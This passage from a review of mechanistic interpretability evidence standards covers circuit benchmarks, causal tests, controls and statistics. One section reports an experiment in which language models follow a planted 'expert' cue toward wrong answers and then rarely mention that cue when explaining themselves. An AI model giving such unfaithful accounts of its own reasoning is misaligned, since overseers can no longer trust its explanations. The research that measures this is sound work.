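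Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, with an algorithm that has a single variable for the order of the names. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

But the flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so a test on new names can detect the problem, at least here. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that a researcher can learn one that works on new inputs. In another experiment, one of three algorithms never scored much above 50%, even with a flexible map. The practical danger is therefore smaller than the theorem suggests.

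Linear maps also tracked the model's learning more closely than flexible ones did. Their scores still sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so a linear map may also perform part of the computation itself. Requiring the map to be linear makes the test more informative only if the network encodes the variable linearly, and the researcher needs separate evidence for that.

### One computation behind many circuits

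One response is to look for what the different explanations share. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for small regions of activation space that are necessary and sufficient for a model to perform a task.

Schiffman trained three small transformers to predict a four-state process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The trained models had almost unrelated weights. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations, and the cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after a change of coordinates, activity in the three cores correlated at about 0.99. The rules Schiffman fitted to the cores also reproduced the main mathematical properties of the original process. The models appeared to perform the same computation in different directions of their activation space.

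Six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters also shared a single direction for subject-verb agreement. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it made the wrong verb form more likely than the correct one. The same models used similar cores for indirect object identification.

This is good evidence that different networks can share a structure that a list of heads would miss. But some of the agreement is unavoidable, because any network that predicts a four-state process well must track the current state, and any model that gets verbs right must distinguish singular from plural. Two networks could share that information and still compute it differently. For example, Schiffman's networks for modular addition all learned rotations, but the rotation speeds differed.

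### Prediction and control without a unique explanation

Another response is that a unique explanation isn't always necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network could judge explanations by how well the explanations help them do so. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the size of an autoencoder to suit the task.

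This is a reasonable position, but the explanations have to keep working outside the original tests. In the four-unit network, the two circuits agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. If both inputs are 0.5, A and B give an output of 0, while C and D give 1. The full network also gives 1, so someone relying on A and B would predict the wrong output. Attempts to control the network can also fail, since deleting A and B would not stop it from computing XOR. Missing the second circuit could be a serious mistake for someone trying to remove a dangerous behavior from a model.

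### Which causal claims survive

Some claims that a component caused a behavior don't depend on having the only explanation.

| Claim | If several explanations fit |
|---|---|
| Changing this component changed the output on these prompts | Survives, because it reports the result of an experiment |
| These components are enough for the behavior | Survives, but other sets may also be enough |
| The behavior needs this component | Survives only if the behavior fails without it, whatever else remains |
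| The network follows this algorithm | Survives if the rival algorithms fail a test that this one passes, using a map that can't do the work itself |
| This feature is one of the model's own units | Needs more than a good reconstruction or a successful intervention |
| This circuit is the mechanism | Fails unless further evidence rules out the others |

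## Tests with known answers and proposed standards of evidence

Some researchers build networks around a mechanism they have chosen and check whether the usual methods find it. They do this because nobody has a full list of the true mechanisms in a trained language model, so retests of well-known circuits can't show how often a cue misleads researchers. Others have proposed standards of evidence for ordinary models.

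### Transformers compiled from programs

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", it works like this:

| Character | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

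The compiler turns steps that look at one token into MLPs and steps that combine tokens into attention heads. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, orders the components so that each can use earlier results, and writes the weights. Here, one MLP computes the second row and one head averages it to get the third. A researcher who applies an interpretability method to the model knows exactly what the method should find.

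A method that works on compiled models might still fail on trained ones, because the two don't look much alike. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained models probably squeeze many features into the same dimensions. The compiler also leaves out normalization, so compiled models can't show the self-repair that normalization causes. Lindner and colleagues say only that a transformer could in principle learn such weights.

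### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test more realistic by using 86 small transformers that have trained weights but still follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they replaced one step's value in the program with its value on another input, made the same swap in the matching component, and penalized the transformer if its output differed from the program's.

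A network can give the right outputs, and respond as predicted when the intended circuit's values are swapped, even though other components also affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components: A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Only A is supposed to matter. B and C cancel, so the network is always right, and swapping in A's value from another run has exactly the predicted effect. But if x is 1 and B's value comes from a run where x is 5, the output is 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 instead of 5. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues therefore also swap the values of components that have no assigned step in the program, and penalize any change in the output.

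The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary networks. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the effects of ablations on accuracy were also closer to those in ordinary networks for the new models than for compiled models. But each model performs only one task, and the model for the John and Mary sentence has three kinds of head, while Wang and colleagues described seven.

The training method also makes these models easier to study. Swapping a component must change the output exactly as the program specifies, so training penalizes any backup that compensates for the swap. Training also leaves components outside the circuit with no effect on the output. Partly for these reasons, a large ablation effect is a better sign that a component belongs to the circuit in these models than it is in GPT-2 small.

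Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five ways to find circuits. The automated method ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests on other models had left this difference unclear. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, did poorly. EAP-IG, which averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs, was competitive with ACDC.

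An explanation has to identify the right components and say what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on these models to test whether AI agents can do the second part. Researchers could use the same models to test other cues, such as whether a neat story makes people trust a false account of a component more.

### A benchmark with one known circuit

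In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods on four tasks: the John and Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They used four ordinary language models and one small model trained to follow a known circuit for the John and Mary task.

In the first part of the benchmark, each method has to find circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections upward. The benchmark scores each circuit's faithfulness as:

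faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The score is a logit difference, so 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the model does. The benchmark combines the results across circuit sizes in two ways. The first is roughly the average faithfulness, where higher is better, and the second is roughly the average distance from 1, where lower is better. If three equally weighted circuits have faithfulness 0.6, 1.4 and 1.0, the average is 1.0, but the average distance from 1 is about 0.27. The first measure is better for finding components that help the model, and the second is better for trying to explain everything the model does.

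The true connections are known only for the small model. For that model, the benchmark measures how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so guessing should score about 0.5. The table compares this score with the distance score for GPT-2 small on the same task.

| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Finding the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
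| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

A good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections. Patching every connection scored best on GPT-2 small but did worse than random at finding the known circuit. Two methods that scored poorly on GPT-2 small found the known circuit about as well as EAP-IG, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues rate as the best method overall.

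This result comes from one small model, however, and the researchers suggest that patching may have scored lower because they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that patching tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when several change together. A score as low as 0.28 suggests that something systematically pushed true connections down the ranking, so the test is worth repeating on other known circuits.

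The second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. A method succeeds if swapping the variable between prompts changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. For answer position in Gemma-2, distributed alignment search averaged 79% across layers, compared with 48% for sparse autoencoder features and 56% for neurons.

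These algorithms are also hypotheses about how the model works. When the researchers looked for a "carry the one" variable in Gemma-2's addition, no method averaged more than 33%. The methods may have missed the variable, or the model may add numbers some other way, and the score doesn't show which.

Later methods have improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that drew only four teams. One team averaged the importance scores that several methods gave each connection, which raised average faithfulness on GPT-2 small's John and Mary task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. But these circuits gave the right name a far larger advantage than the model did, so they don't reproduce its behavior. Another team dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the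 data. This brought circuits slightly closer to the model on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama they were further from it than EAP-IG's circuits, at a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.14. The paper lists no results for the new methods on the known circuit, so it isn't clear that they are better at finding true connections.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents software for running different methods and tests together, warns that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of the methods.

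### Checklists and disclosure rules

With no answer key, researchers can at least make it easier to see what a claim depends on. Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist that asks authors to state:

1. What exactly they measured
2. Which of Pearl's levels their method reaches
3. Which level their claim needs
4. Whether the method reaches that level
5. Which alternatives they have not ruled out
6. What they varied to test robustness, such as the prompts or the ablation method
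7. Which models and tasks the claim covers

A paper that trains a probe and reports that the model "computes" a property would fail the second to fourth items. A paper would fail the last item if it took a result from English sentences in GPT-2 small and presented it as a claim about language models in general.

Lin and Liu want researchers to state in a paper's abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, researchers would list their assumptions, give a test or possible finding that would count against each one, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. This is meant to catch the mistake of treating a high faithfulness score as proof of a mechanism.

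For the "Mary" circuit, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route to the answer, patching does not activate other routes, and the logit difference captures the behavior. The completeness test had already cast doubt on the first assumption, and the rule would have required Wang and colleagues to explain how this affected their main claim.

Both groups' rules allow weak experiments, as long as authors describe them accurately. Joshi and colleagues also recommend patching in both directions, which improves the experiment because denoising can find redundant heads that noising misses. But they treat uniqueness as a separate question, because a component can pass in both directions on the tested prompts even if the model uses another route on other prompts.

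### Matched controls

A large effect may have nothing to do with the concept that a researcher meant to change. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes to subtract the effect of a matched control:

specificity = effect of the targeted intervention − effect of the control

The control should come from the same procedure and be applied at the same place in the model, but carry no information about the concept. The result counts as evidence only if the intervention's effect differs reliably from the control's in the predicted direction.

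Eftekharizadeh tested this on models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the models still used the cue internally while producing the explanation.

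In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the cue very well (R² = 0.95). In all three repetitions, changing activations along this direction affected the explanation step more than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. Many studies would stop at that comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also shuffled the cue labels and fitted a new direction with the same procedure. The new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the direction representing the cue, and Eftekharizadeh counted the result as a failure.

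A fourth model passed on one measure, but its targeted and control edits differed in size. Edits along two directions of the same length can be unequal, so researchers have to measure the edits too.

Eftekharizadeh also treats passing the control as necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. Failing it means only that the claim is "not established", because the model could use the cue through an untested route.

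### Statistics for repeated testing

A search over many components can go wrong in the same way as the scan of the dead salmon. If a researcher tests 100 components that have no effect, each at the 5% level, about five will appear to have one. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the researcher accepts only p-values below 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes small real effects harder to detect.

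Checking one result repeatedly causes a similar problem. A researcher might look after 100 prompts, again after 500, and stop as soon as the result seems convincing. Each look is another chance for the result to seem convincing by luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends confidence sequences, which give an interval for every sample size. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time.

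For scores between 0 and 1, a simple interval for a sample size fixed in advance extends this far on each side of the average:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

n is the number of prompts and δ is the allowed error rate, such as 0.05. To cover every sample size, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These error rates add up to δ over all values of n. With 2,000 prompts, the replacement increases the margin from about 0.03 to 0.07.

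A second method gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little. It tests each possible value of the true average with an imaginary gambler, who bets on each new score in a game that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the researcher can rule out any value for which this happens. With 2,000 prompts on the John and Mary task, the margin was about 0.005.

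The tests therefore need fairly few samples. Asiaee restored circuits of 3 to 13 heads in runs on altered prompts and measured how much of the normal logit difference came back. The gambling method confirmed that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% after 102 samples, while the simpler method needed 1,875. In simulations with repeated checking, the gambling method's intervals contained the true value 93% to 100% of the time, and the low end is slightly under the 95% that the other experiments aimed for.

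Asiaee acknowledges that precise statistics can't show that the score measures the right thing. This score caps recovery at 100%, which could hide a circuit that overshoots. The three name movers alone recovered 96%, but this doesn't show that they are the whole mechanism, because late heads already carry the results of earlier ones.

### Predictions made in advance

An explanation can fit its original data because researchers adjusted it until it did. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model and a dataset in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. Since every example in the dataset fits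 both explanations, a researcher could distinguish them by first stating what each predicts for a new example, such as a sentence about a man with another job, and then testing the model on it.

Eftekharizadeh applied a similar rule to the study of explanations. Each method was developed on one set of questions, remaining choices such as the layer were settled on a second, and a third was kept for a single final test. After a failure on the third set, the rule did not allow another attempt with a new method. It also ruled out choosing the layer where the intervention worked best, since that would turn the test into another search.

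The most useful predictions are those that don't also follow from rival accounts. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a second mention of "Mary" would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes, but they admitted that someone could have guessed this without knowing the circuit.

### One claim, tested step by step

Take the claim that the name movers cause GPT-2 small to write "Mary". Most of the tests already exist, and each one changes what a careful researcher could write:

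| Test | Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compare attention with scores | The more these heads attend to a name, the more they raise its score | "Attention from these heads predicts their effect on a name's score" |
| Patch their direct effect | The right name's lead falls | "Changing these heads directly lowers the right name's lead" |
| Compare with other heads | They copy names in over 95% of samples, an average head in under 20% | "These heads raise the right name's score, probably by copying it" |
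| Ablate all three | The lead falls by only 5% | "They normally do this, but the model can manage without them" |
| Restore all three in an altered run | At least 95% of the lead returns | "Restoring them is enough to bring back nearly all of the lead, if the rest of the model is intact" |
| Check the model's mistakes | The full 26-head circuit matches only 15% of them | "This describes how the model usually gets the name right" |

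Two of the tests could be stricter. Heads from the same layers with outputs of similar size would be a better-matched control than an average head. The researchers also searched all 144 heads, so at the 5% level about seven heads with no effect would pass by chance. Naming the three heads beforehand and testing them on new sentences would address this.

The final claim might be that, on sentences like these, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 normally raise the correct name's score, probably by copying the name, and that other heads compensate if these three are removed. Readers can use this claim to predict the result of the next ablation.

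### The case against heavy standards

Stricter tests take more time and computing power. The number of runs needed to patch every connection grows with the number of connections, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues could not do it for their larger models. Controls and repeated searches multiply the number of runs. If every early idea had to pass all these tests, researchers would try fewer ideas. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work or make publication harder, and that a narrow claim with clear limits is worth more than a broad one without them. Narrowing a claim by writing "correlates with" instead of "computes" takes almost no extra work.

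Rules can also become a formality. Lin and Liu accept that authors might paste in a standard paragraph of assumptions, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory ones. That may be hard, since their two coders often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. They exempt papers without causal claims, which is their answer to people who see interpretability as engineering. The exemption could reward authors for choosing vague verbs, although the requirement to state whether a claim is causal should make that harder.

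A deeper objection is that a complete causal account may be the wrong goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists six orientations in the field, including "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, and "pragmatic" interpretability. Nanda and colleagues defended the pragmatic view in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues summarize it, researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by how the model behaves on those tasks. A better score on a measure such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations would not count as progress by itself. Autoencoders can score well on such measures even when the network has random weights, which gives this view some support.

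Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task means little unless it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite probes, built on sparse autoencoder features, that stopped working when the data changed. They take this to mean that the training data hadn't determined which features would carry over to new data, and that researchers could have predicted the failure by asking earlier whether it had.

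A pragmatist could answer that the researchers needed a better test task, one that included the changed data. A better task is enough when people can collect examples of the situations they care about, as with a filter for a known type of request, but not when a system will face situations that nobody can sample in advance. Researchers then need some other reason to expect the method to keep working, and knowing the mechanism can provide one. But a causal account tested on only one kind of sentence may also fail on other kinds, so it needs varied tests too.

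The two sides are closer to agreement on wording. Joshi and colleagues' examples of good work include an applied study of probes for monitoring a deployed system. The study reports where the probes worked and where they failed to generalize, and makes no claim about what the model computes.
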